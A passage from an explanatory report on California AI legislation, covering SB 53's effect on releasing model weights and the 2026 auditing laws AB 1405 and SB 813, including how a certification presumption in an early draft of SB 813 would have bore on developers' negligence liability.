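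SB 53 therefore gives developers little reason to withhold weights. Its effect on open releases is harder to judge because it has been in force for less than a year and companies also keep models private for commercial reasons.

### The 2026 auditing laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to take steps by 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess AI risks, according to the bill's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

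SB 813 could have changed developers' liability considerably. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill presumed that a developer had exercised reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. The grid's owner could still have rebutted this presumption and won by proving that the developer was careless. The owner would also have had a good argument that the certificate did not apply to the stranger's altered copy.

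This presumption does not appear in the summary of the final law. The 2026 laws instead prepare for audits that the state might require later. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". For now, a developer could offer a favourable assessment as evidence that it had been careful, but a court would still decide whether it had been, under ordinary negligence law.
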